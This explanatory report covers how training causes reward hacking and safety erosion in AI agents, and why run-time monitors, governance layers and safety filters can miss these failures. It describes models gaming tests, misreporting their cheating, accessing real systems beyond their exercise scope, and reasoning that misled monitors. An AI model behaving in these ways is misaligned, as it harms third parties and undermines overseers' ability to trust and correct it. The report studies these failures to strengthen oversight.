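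The result for tools has no earlier rate to compare it with, so it does not strictly show erosion. In a typical case, an agent wrote a tool to unpack an archive file. The tool was adequate for that job but dangerous when the agent later used it on an archive that might overwrite system files.

The workflow, which looked harmless, asked the same model for three independent answers and then combined them, tending to favour the most detailed. A refusal has little detail, so it would usually lose to any answer that complied. If the model refuses on 36.3% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will refuse on all three only 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The workflow could therefore have removed most of the refusals without making the model any more willing to comply.

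Memory had the largest effect on refusals. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarised the strategies that had succeeded. Shao and colleagues then added those summaries to its prompt and gave it harmful coding requests. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights were the same throughout.

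An agent can also learn from its memories to chase good ratings, a form of reward hacking that requires no training. In 40 test cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the researchers gave leading models records of past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60% of cases, several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had been rated well before but harmed the user or the business. Without the records, none did so in any case.

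An agent can lose its safety behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved safely until about the 50th. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By the 60th conversation, its safety had collapsed. A safety test at the 50th would have found little wrong, and testing the underlying model without the agent's memory would probably have found nothing wrong at any point.

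## Why can run-time monitoring and governance layers miss these failures?

A run-time monitor inspects what a deployed agent does, and a governance layer controls what it may do, but neither usually has a record of how the agent was trained. An agent that has learned to fake results may do so using only permitted actions, and one that has lost a safeguard may carry out a request it would previously have refused. Monitors still catch many failures, and those that block dangerous actions have done well in tests. Monitors are least reliable when they repeat the checks used in training or depend on the agent's explanation of its actions.

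AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A complete log of an agent's actions can show what the agent is doing without showing whether it is working as intended.

### What governance layers check

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a governance layer that they designed at the bank Barclays. It has six parts:

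- **Risk score:** Twelve criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, measure how independently an agent acts, how much it adapts and how much it remembers. Agents with higher scores get closer oversight.
- **Event log:** The system records plans, goals and memory use as well as tool calls and messages.
- **Permissions:** The system reconsiders what the agent may access when its goal or circumstances change.
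- **Sequence rules:** These cover the order and timing of events. For example, a manager may have to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds.
- **Drift detection:** The system compares the agent's behaviour with its usual behaviour when pursuing the same goal.
- **Containment:** Responses range from closer monitoring to moving the agent into a simulated environment where its actions have no outside effect.

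The risk score depends on what an agent can do, so it stays the same if training teaches the agent to cheat.

In tests on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations. Gemini models wrote the scenarios and logs and judged the results. Each log contained a series of events that amounted to a violation, such as a skipped approval, so the test shows that MI9 can find violations that leave a trace, but not whether it would catch an agent that faked a result and left an ordinary-looking log. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude harms that arise from pretraining and data, and problems that the event log does not capture.

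Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, set out the logic of such systems more formally. An agent may have good reason to read a customer database and good reason to send an email, but doing one after the other could leak data. Their system therefore checks each proposed action in the light of everything the agent has done so far. It applies a set of fixed rules (the paper calls them policies, a word that here means the trained model). Each rule j gives the probability that the action would break it:

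p_j(A, P, s, Σ), between 0 and 1

Here A is the agent's registered details, P is the path of steps so far, s is the proposed action, and Σ is a shared record covering all the organisation's agents. The system combines the rules into a single score:

v = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If two rules give 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Depending on the score, the system lets the action proceed, pauses it (for instance, to ask a person for approval) or blocks it and ends the task.

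None of the four inputs describes how the agent was trained. The registered details include the agent's purpose, owner, risk class and tools, plus a digital fingerprint of its definition. The fingerprint reveals changes made after registration, but training damage happens before registration.

### The limits that Kaptein and colleagues admit

The paper presents no experimental results, and all three authors work at Kyvvu, a company developing a system of this kind. But they are candid about its limits.

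The main problem is that Kyvvu's scores are not calibrated. A score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of a violation, but the scores currently indicate only how serious a concern is. Calibrating them would require many past runs in which people had identified the violations.

The formula can also give harmless actions high scores. If 50 rules each give a harmless action a score of 0.02, the combined score is 0.64. A threshold low enough to catch subtle problems could then block a lot of ordinary work.

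If an agent writes a script and runs it in a single step, the rules apply to it as one action, whatever the script does. An agent's behaviour can also shift gradually, with every step staying below the threshold.

The most important limit of the governance layer for training-time failures is the assumption that agents do not plan around it. Kaptein and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile, and accept that their system catches incidental violations but cannot anticipate strategic behaviour. The assumption already looks doubtful for some models, since OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on.

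### When the monitor shares the grader's blind spot

If a developer reuses the training grader as a run-time monitor, any cheat that got past the grader in training will also get past the monitor. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's empty model file passed every automatic check in its environment, so running those checks again would not have exposed it.

Training selects for the cheats that the grader misses, so a detection rate measured before training can overstate the share it catches afterwards. In a hypothetical example, a grader catches 90 of every 100 cheats that an untrained agent tries, and gives those 90 a score of 0 and the other ten a score of 1. With the KL penalty used earlier (β = 0.2), training multiplies the ratio of missed to caught cheats by about 148, from 10 per 90 to about 1,480 per 90. The unchanged grader would then catch only about 6% of the trained agent's cheats.

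One way to catch these failures is to give the monitor information that the grader lacked. Thaman exposed the empty file by recomputing answers on hidden data, but he knew the right answers. A company that asks an agent to investigate an unexplained fault usually doesn't know the answer, and checking the agent's conclusion may take as long as doing the investigation.

A different language model may also help if it does not make the same mistakes. This needs testing, because policies trained against one judge have sometimes fooled a stronger one too.

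### When the baseline comes after the damage

Drift detection needs a baseline, a record of normal behaviour. If the system collects this baseline from the deployed agent, it will record any damage from training as normal.

The agent in the first section asks permission before deleting a file. Suppose training lowers its probability of asking from 0.9 to 0.5. MI9 measures changes in event patterns with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each of two distributions to their midpoint. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. The agent's divergence from the model before training is about 0.10, but its divergence from its own first weeks in use is 0, because it already asked only half the time then.

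MI9 can take a new agent's first baseline from agents with similar goals. This helps if those agents don't have the same training-time failure, but agents built on the same model probably do.

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping records from an earlier checkpoint and running both versions on the same tasks. The comparison will show that the agent has changed, but not whether the change is good. Training is meant to change behaviour, so a divergence of 0.10 could equally come from an improvement, and someone still has to decide which earlier behaviours the agent should keep.

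Drift detection is better suited to agents that keep learning after release. The simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 conversations before it suddenly began granting unreasonable refunds, so a baseline from those conversations would have been sound.

### Permitted actions and missing safeguards

An agent can do dishonest work using only actions it has permission to take. In Transluce's study, a coding agent deleted a test it could not convert and reported the whole set as converted. Editing files and writing reports are normal parts of a coding agent's job.

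A rule based on the agent's path, such as one requiring approval before the agent deletes a test, could catch this. Rules can also make up for some lost safeguards. One example from Kaptein and colleagues blocks access to personal data unless the agent has first run a check for such data, so it works even if the agent would not have run the check on its own.

However, someone must think of each rule in advance. A model's trained refusals, which safety erosion removes, also cover requests that nobody anticipated. If a coding agent is allowed to write and run programs, harmful and useful programs involve the same types of action, so a monitor has to judge what a program is for to tell them apart.

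Permissions can even mislead the agent. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the network allowed the connection. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

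Anthropic then replayed the incident from several points. The model took some action against the company's system in about 69% of replays when nothing was changed. A notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered this to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model read data rather than changing it. A firm instruction from the operator lowered it to 0%. Clear run-time limits can therefore prevent real harm even when a model's judgement is poor, but only if they cover the situation that arises. None of the original instructions stated which systems were in scope.

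### Can a monitor rely on the agent's own account?

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined five models on cybersecurity tasks. Each task asked a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within stated limits. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, each from 475 runs:

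| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

That is about 261 runs out of 2,375. The difference between the top and bottom rates is too large to be due to chance, but neighbouring models are too close to rank. AISI saw no clear relationship between ability and cheating, and thinks training techniques strongly affect the rate.

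When AISI later asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they mentioned the action but said it was allowed. AISI accepts that some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding, and a model that misunderstands the rules can't reliably report breaking them.

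Reading the models' reasoning did not solve the problem either. They often cheated without writing anything about it. Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so these findings cover only three of the five models.

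A monitor found the cheating in this study, so the study is not an argument against monitoring. The monitor was a language model that read the actions and the reasoning. AISI revised it several times and tested it on cheats that people had identified by hand. It may still have missed some, and AISI also reviews transcripts manually before publishing results about a model's abilities.

Ordinary security systems helped too. A model working on a misconfigured task that had no solution set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's evaluation system. In a separate incident on 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network. Neither alert depended on what the model wrote about its intentions.

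### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic's incidents allow a more direct comparison, because the company ran several monitors on the same transcripts. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. In another incident, an internal research model broke into a third party's system and stopped once it realised the system was real.

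Two of the monitors gave mixed results. One, the "auto mode" in Anthropic's coding product, checks each proposed action before it runs. The other, an offline monitor, reads transcripts afterwards. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions like these.

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor | Offline monitor without the model's reasoning |
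|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Missed it, flagging about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it | Flagged nothing |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it, flagging about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that nothing was real. When given the same actions and results without the reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

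But hiding the reasoning would have made the monitor less effective in the other case. It caught the internal research model only because the model identified the harm it had done and wrote about it in its reasoning. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raised an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

Anthropic's newest monitors are designed to detect attempts to leave a sandbox and can halt a run in progress. In Anthropic's tests, they reliably caught such attempts. This is the best evidence against the view that run-time monitoring can't catch these failures, although the tests used the type of incident the monitors were built to detect.

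Anthropic's filters against cybersecurity misuse would also have blocked the three incidents it tested, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably to the description of the exercise itself. They would have stopped an honest attempt just as quickly, which is why developers switch such filters off for these exercises. When Anthropic applied the filters only to the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet.

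People can make the same mistake as the offline monitor. In its first report, in July, Anthropic suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. Replays gave it reason to doubt them. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the individual results without the preceding context were also much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model did not simply lack the ability to do so.

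### When training removes the warning signs

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

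A rough calculation shows how this could mislead a monitor. Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would then have mentioned 80 hacks in its reasoning, down from about 89, and left out 46, up from about 11. Someone counting only the mentioned hacks would conclude that hacking had fallen by a tenth.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from a single small run. The run with the penalty also shows how a training mistake can disable a monitoring method that the developer plans to use later, even if nobody changes the monitor.

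In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) considered monitoring of written reasoning imperfect, like every other known form of oversight, but promising enough to invest in. They warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions could affect it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make leading models possible to monitor. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

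### Anthropic's search for a cause in training

A monitor can detect that an agent did something harmful, but not why the agent was inclined to do it. Anthropic therefore searched its training records for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with its task.

Researchers wrote 12 scenarios that tended to bring out biased reasoning, ran each model through them five times and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models scored worse than Mythos 5, which averaged about 4. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Biased reasoning had therefore generally declined, even though Anthropic had not been measuring it.

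The researchers then searched the reinforcement learning runs and found milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in the run and 2.0% late in the run. The most common form, at 42.1% of the flagged episodes, was arguing that the tests would not check something. Anthropic concluded that its environments did not directly encourage such reasoning, because it should have become more common if training had consistently rewarded it.

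One narrower pattern seemed closer to the incident. In about 0.025% of training episodes, or 250 in every million, Mythos 5 justified a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, including some faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The model was right that these environments were simulated, and it may have learned to assume the same whenever it was unsure. But this pattern also became less common during training, so it does not settle the question.

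Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised in environments that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish a task. It released the other version, trained without them, which employees found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on the company's alignment tests at the time. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual behaviour, but it has not identified a single root cause.

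Reward hacking may partly explain the cyberattack that OpenAI models carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and tested eight production models in it, none of which attacked the simulated company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to hack its reward attacked the company in 38% of runs. This shows that a history of reward hacking can lead to such attacks, but not that it caused the real incidents.

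All this evidence came from checkpoints, training transcripts and discarded versions of the model. A customer's governance layer would have had none of it.

### Safety filters can forget too

Many systems place a safety filter between the agent and its users. The filter is often a smaller language model that classifies requests or answers as safe or harmful. Companies may fine-tune it for their own products, and it can then forget what it learned earlier, just as the agent can. A paper at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) found that fine-tuning on harmless data broke safety filters.

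An agent and its filter may fail together if fine-tuning weakens both. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the standard Llama model answered 6.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 75.4% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful answers. About 0.6% of harmful requests would get a harmful answer past the filter before the agent was fine-tuned, and about 7.5% would afterwards. If fine-tuning also reduced the filter's detection rate to 30%, the figure would be about 53%.

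A failing filter is easy to overlook because it raises fewer alarms, which also happens when an agent behaves well. But a developer can test for this relatively easily by running the filter on a fixed set of harmful examples after every update, and can restore the previous version if the new one does worse. Training cannot degrade fixed rules in this way, because they have no weights to change. MI9's detection logic and simple restrictions on which files and networks an agent can reach both consist of such rules.

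### How much would a good monitor miss?

People would still have some work to do even if a monitor had none of these faults. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and cheats in 0.8% of them, the rate Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose also that the monitor detects 90% of the cheating runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cheating runs | 72 | 8 |
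| 9,920 honest runs | about 99 | about 9,821 |

The monitor raises about 171 alarms, of which 58% are false. It misses eight cheats, and nothing distinguishes them from the thousands of honest runs. As the cheating rate falls, a larger share of alarms are false, so reviewers may start to dismiss alarms just as the remaining cheats become hardest to find.

A second monitor with the same accuracy would cut the missed cheats from eight to about one if its errors were independent of the first's, but all eight could still go undetected if both monitors missed the same kinds of cheating. Investigating every run that either monitor flagged would roughly double the false alarms, to about 197, if the monitors' false alarms were also independent.

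A monitor's detection rate applies only to the runs that reach it. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it did not include all the runs with internet access.

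### What outsiders can see of training

If run-time evidence is incomplete, regulators and auditors need some view of training. Existing arrangements provide this to very different degrees.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes furthest in its written commitments. It asks developers of the most capable models to give the EU's AI Office a report on how they trained each model and assessed its risks. It also expects them to evaluate models at suitable points during development, not only at the end. The Act itself requires developers to document what a model is designed to optimise for, which is close to asking about its proxy reward. But an accurate description can still be too general to reveal these failures. For example, a developer could truthfully report that it rewarded successful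 coding work without mentioning that agents could edit the tests, or how often they did.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, also voluntary, mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It recommends limiting what agents can access, making people accountable for them, testing them before release and monitoring them afterwards. These are sensible measures against many run-time errors and can also limit the harm from training-time failures, but an organisation could take all of them without learning anything about how its supplier trained the model. Its tests would reveal forgetting or weakened refusals only if they checked for these problems and the organisation knew how the previous version behaved.

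In the United States, six companies have agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. The Accord is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Auditors could check whether a reward was faulty or a safeguard disappeared if they can examine training transcripts, graders and earlier checkpoints, but they will face the same difficulty as a run-time monitor if they see only written procedures and the finished model.

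In a review from October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described the company's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

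METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic for its investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

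## What can be done during training, and how well does it work?

Training-time remedies work best when developers know exactly which behaviour to penalise or protect. In small models, replaying a few hundred safety examples preserved nearly all refusals, and penalising every cheat stopped a model from learning to cheat. Realistic monitors miss some cheats, though, and training then favours those. Testing saved checkpoints can reveal damage that the remedies did not prevent, but only if the tests cover that kind of damage.

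### A brake on both hacking and forgetting

The KL penalty reduces both reward hacking and forgetting by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The reward model's errors are usually rarest near that point, so the policy exploits fewer of them. The policy also keeps more of its old behaviour.

The penalty also limits learning, especially of skills the model rarely shows at the start. With a pass-or-fail reward and β at 0.2, the best policy has about 148 times the starting odds of success. A skill that starts at 10% can reach 94%, but one that starts at 0.1% reaches only 13%. Lowering β to 0.1 would let the rarer skill reach 96%, but an equally rare cheat could then become just as common.

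At ordinary strengths, the penalty doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used one throughout, and their model still learned to hack the reward in all ten unmonitored runs on hard coding problems.

The KL penalty also has the gap that Luo and colleagues identified. Developers usually average it over the training prompts, so changes in the model's behaviour on other prompts don't add to it. Suppose a model's coding answers stay the same while its refusals of harmful requests fall from 95% to 26%. The divergence on harmful requests is about 1.66, but if all the training prompts are about coding, the penalty is zero. Even if one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the average divergence would be only 0.0017, and with β at 0.2 the penalty would be about 0.0003.

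Closing the gap requires a separate penalty, with its own weight, on prompts that represent the behaviour worth keeping. Marek and colleagues used this approach to preserve general knowledge, applying the penalty to passages the model had written itself. The most reliable method for preserving refusals, described below, works similarly.

### Penalising or discarding cheats

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares remedies for reward hacking on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one environment, the model can overwrite the tests that grade its code. In the other, a medical conversation, it earns part of the reward for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. With the best remedies, the model performed about as well as one trained without the loophole and showed no significant increase in hacking.

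The researchers' earlier post, *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), gives results for the coding environment. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer, but not that the model could replace it by defining its own function with that name. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and after training it cheated on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

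The researchers tried three remedies, with three training runs for each setting:

- **Penalty:** When a monitor flags an answer as a cheat, the model loses as much reward as a correct solution earns.
- **Screening:** Training ignores flagged answers altogether.
- **Inoculation prompting:** The training prompt invites the cheat, but the test prompt does not.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Screening did slightly worse because it let through correct answers that also replaced the tests, so the model replaced the tests more and more often. Both remedies left the model better at coding than one trained without the loophole, and the researchers could not explain why.

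Less accurate monitors gave less predictable results. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of the three penalty runs still learned to cheat, and cheating averaged 15%. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only 80% of the time, but the penalty based on it reduced cheating to 0%. When the researchers used the same probe for screening, one run learned to cheat.

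They also tried Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of cheats but was right only about half the time overall, because it flagged many honest answers. Using its verdicts as a penalty still gave some protection, but when they used them for screening, two of the three runs learned to cheat. Both methods made the model being trained noticeably worse at learning to code.

In the post, inoculation prompting protected the model only modestly, and the results varied widely between runs. The prompt that best prevented cheating also harmed coding performance the most. These findings don't contradict Anthropic's better results with the method, because Anthropic tested whether cheating spreads to other behaviour, while the post measured whether the cheating itself persisted.

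### How large a penalty is needed?

A penalty works only if cheating earns less than an honest attempt. In the coding environment that Wong and colleagues used for their follow-up, an answer earns 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 if the code compiles. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time and each flag costs 3. On average, a cheat then earns

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

and an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns

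0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts earn more reward on average, but training compares attempts at the same problem. When the model can't solve a problem, an honest attempt earns only 0.2, while a cheat earns 0.8. The penalty would have to exceed 3.75 to remove the incentive to cheat on such problems.

Easier problems should therefore reduce cheating, and they did. Without a monitor, every run learned to cheat on problems the model initially solved 20% of the time, but only 60% of runs did on problems it initially solved 49% of the time. Cheating also appeared about 70 steps later on the easier set. Real training showed the same pattern as the invented easy and hard tasks earlier.

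### Why penalties can favour undetected cheats

Cheating that the monitor misses still earns full reward, so training makes it more common. Wong and colleagues observed this in the follow-up, which used ten runs per setting. With simple penalties from a probe or a judge, most runs still learned to cheat, and their answers increasingly had features that misled the monitor.

The judge, Qwen3 235B, lost 43% of its accuracy in the runs the researchers examined. Three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% of theirs on the same answers. A developer who trains against one monitor and keeps another for checking can't assume that the second is unaffected.

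Simulated monitors with random errors prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors leave the model no pattern to exploit. A monitor's accuracy before training therefore poorly predicts how well it will work. Four monitors were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy once the model trained against them.

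The probes failed differently. Models first learned cheats that the probe had always missed, and later their internal activity shifted so that the probe no longer detected cheats it would once have caught. Screening prevented this shift, but some models still learned the cheats that the probe had always missed.

The earlier post reported no cheating with a probe and a penalty. That probe was trained on examples of this cheat, while the basic probes in the follow-up were trained on other datasets. Three runs may also have been too few to reveal the problem.

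Stronger penalties prevented more cheating. But with the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, training broke down in 40% of runs, and the model gave almost only wrong answers in those runs.

Wong and colleagues then tested an improved design in two other environments. They made the monitor more sensitive and the problems easier, and used either a stronger judge or a probe with screening. In the medical environment, flattery fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe but did not fall with the judge. In a third environment, where the model wrote biographies and could earn more by inventing facts, the judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9.

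All these results come from one 4-billion-parameter model that did not write out its reasoning, in environments whose loopholes the researchers already knew. EleutherAI's experiments suggest that Qwen models carry cheating over to new problems less readily than GPT-OSS models, so the same remedies might work less well on other models. Wong and colleagues stress that no remedy fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring can't replace careful environment design. Thaman's hardened environments, which removed most cheating with almost no loss of performance, support that advice.

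Other experiments with Qwen models point to two alternatives. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that removing cheating examples from the fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. This filtering has to happen before fine-tuning, and someone has to recognise the cheats in the data. In the same study, penalties and prompts also brought hacking below 20%, but the prompts did not preserve performance on the real task. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a method that reduces the credit an answer receives in training if it looks like a shortcut. This substantially reduced hacking in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and restored their coding performance.

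### Preserving refusals during fine-tuning

Developers trying to prevent safety erosion at least know in advance what they want to keep. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods designed to prevent forgetting also preserve refusals. They imitated a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. First they gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. Then they fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or programming.

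They compared six methods:

- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety.
- **Learning without Forgetting (LwF)** penalises changes in the model's internal states on the customer's data, and needs no safety examples.
- **A-GEM** stores safety examples and alters any training step that would make the model do worse on them.
- **Dark Experience Replay (DER)** stores safety prompts with the original model's raw output scores, and penalises departures from those scores.
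- **Refresh Learning** replays safety examples and deliberately unlearns some unimportant information at each step.
- **MagMax** merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps whichever change was larger, the one from safety training or the one from the new task.

A-GEM's correction uses the dot product from the account of gradient interference. If the task gradient g_task and the safety gradient g_safe have a negative dot product, A-GEM replaces the task gradient with

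g_task − (g_task · g_safe / |g_safe|²) g_safe

The new gradient has a dot product of zero with the safety gradient, so to a first approximation the step leaves safety unchanged. In the earlier network with two weights, ordinary training on task B raised task A's loss from 0 to 2. With this correction, once w1 starts to rise, w2 falls to compensate. At a step size of 0.1, the weights end near (3, −0.8), which solves B and leaves a loss of 0.02 on A.

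These are the results after harmless fine-tuning:

| Method | Harmful requests answered after maths | Maths score | Harmful requests answered after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
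| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

The three methods that use stored safety examples preserved refusals almost completely and lost no more than 3 points on either task. Refresh Learning, however, lost about 8 points on film reviews. EWC preserved refusals least well after maths training and also reduced programming performance the most.

LwF compares the old and new models only on the customer's data, so it has the same gap as the usual KL penalty. It still worked well here, which shows that the gap does not always matter in practice. It mattered when Alssum and colleagues added harmful examples to the maths data:

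| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

DER measures the change on safety prompts directly, and it preserved safety even when almost a third of the data was harmful. With LwF, safety dropped sharply between 10% and 20% harmful data. The exact point of the drop is uncertain because the reported LwF safety figures for clean data and for 10% harmful data are identical or nearly so on all three tasks, which may be a copying error.

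Using safety examples also made the models too cautious. After fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples, DER models refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, while LwF models refused at most 3.0%. Lisa, which also uses safety data, refused up to 23.5%, though it answered fewer harmful requests than DER on two of the three tasks.

DER worked with few examples. In the maths experiment, the model answered 2.3% of harmful requests when DER used 250 examples and 3.5% when it used 50. But Alssum and colleagues had the original safety data because they had done the safety training themselves. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't have that data. They also tested written answers rather than agents' actions, and Yang and colleagues' search agents show that refusals can survive in one but fail in the other.

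### Choosing which safety examples to add

A developer without the original data can mix in other safety examples. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, examined which examples help most. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 everyday instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. Another model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful).

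Direct refusals of harmful requests helped more than other safe answers, such as a careful reply to a sensitive question. The most consistent results came from refusals that covered many kinds of harm:

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread evenly over kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

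The choice of safety examples mattered most when there were around 100 to 150, and hardly at all when there were 1,000. Pham and colleagues highlight a 41% reduction in harm from adding 100 selected examples, compared with adding none. Adding 100 random examples reduced harm by 22%. In both cases, the 100 examples were 0.5% of the training data, not 0.05% as the paper's abstract states.

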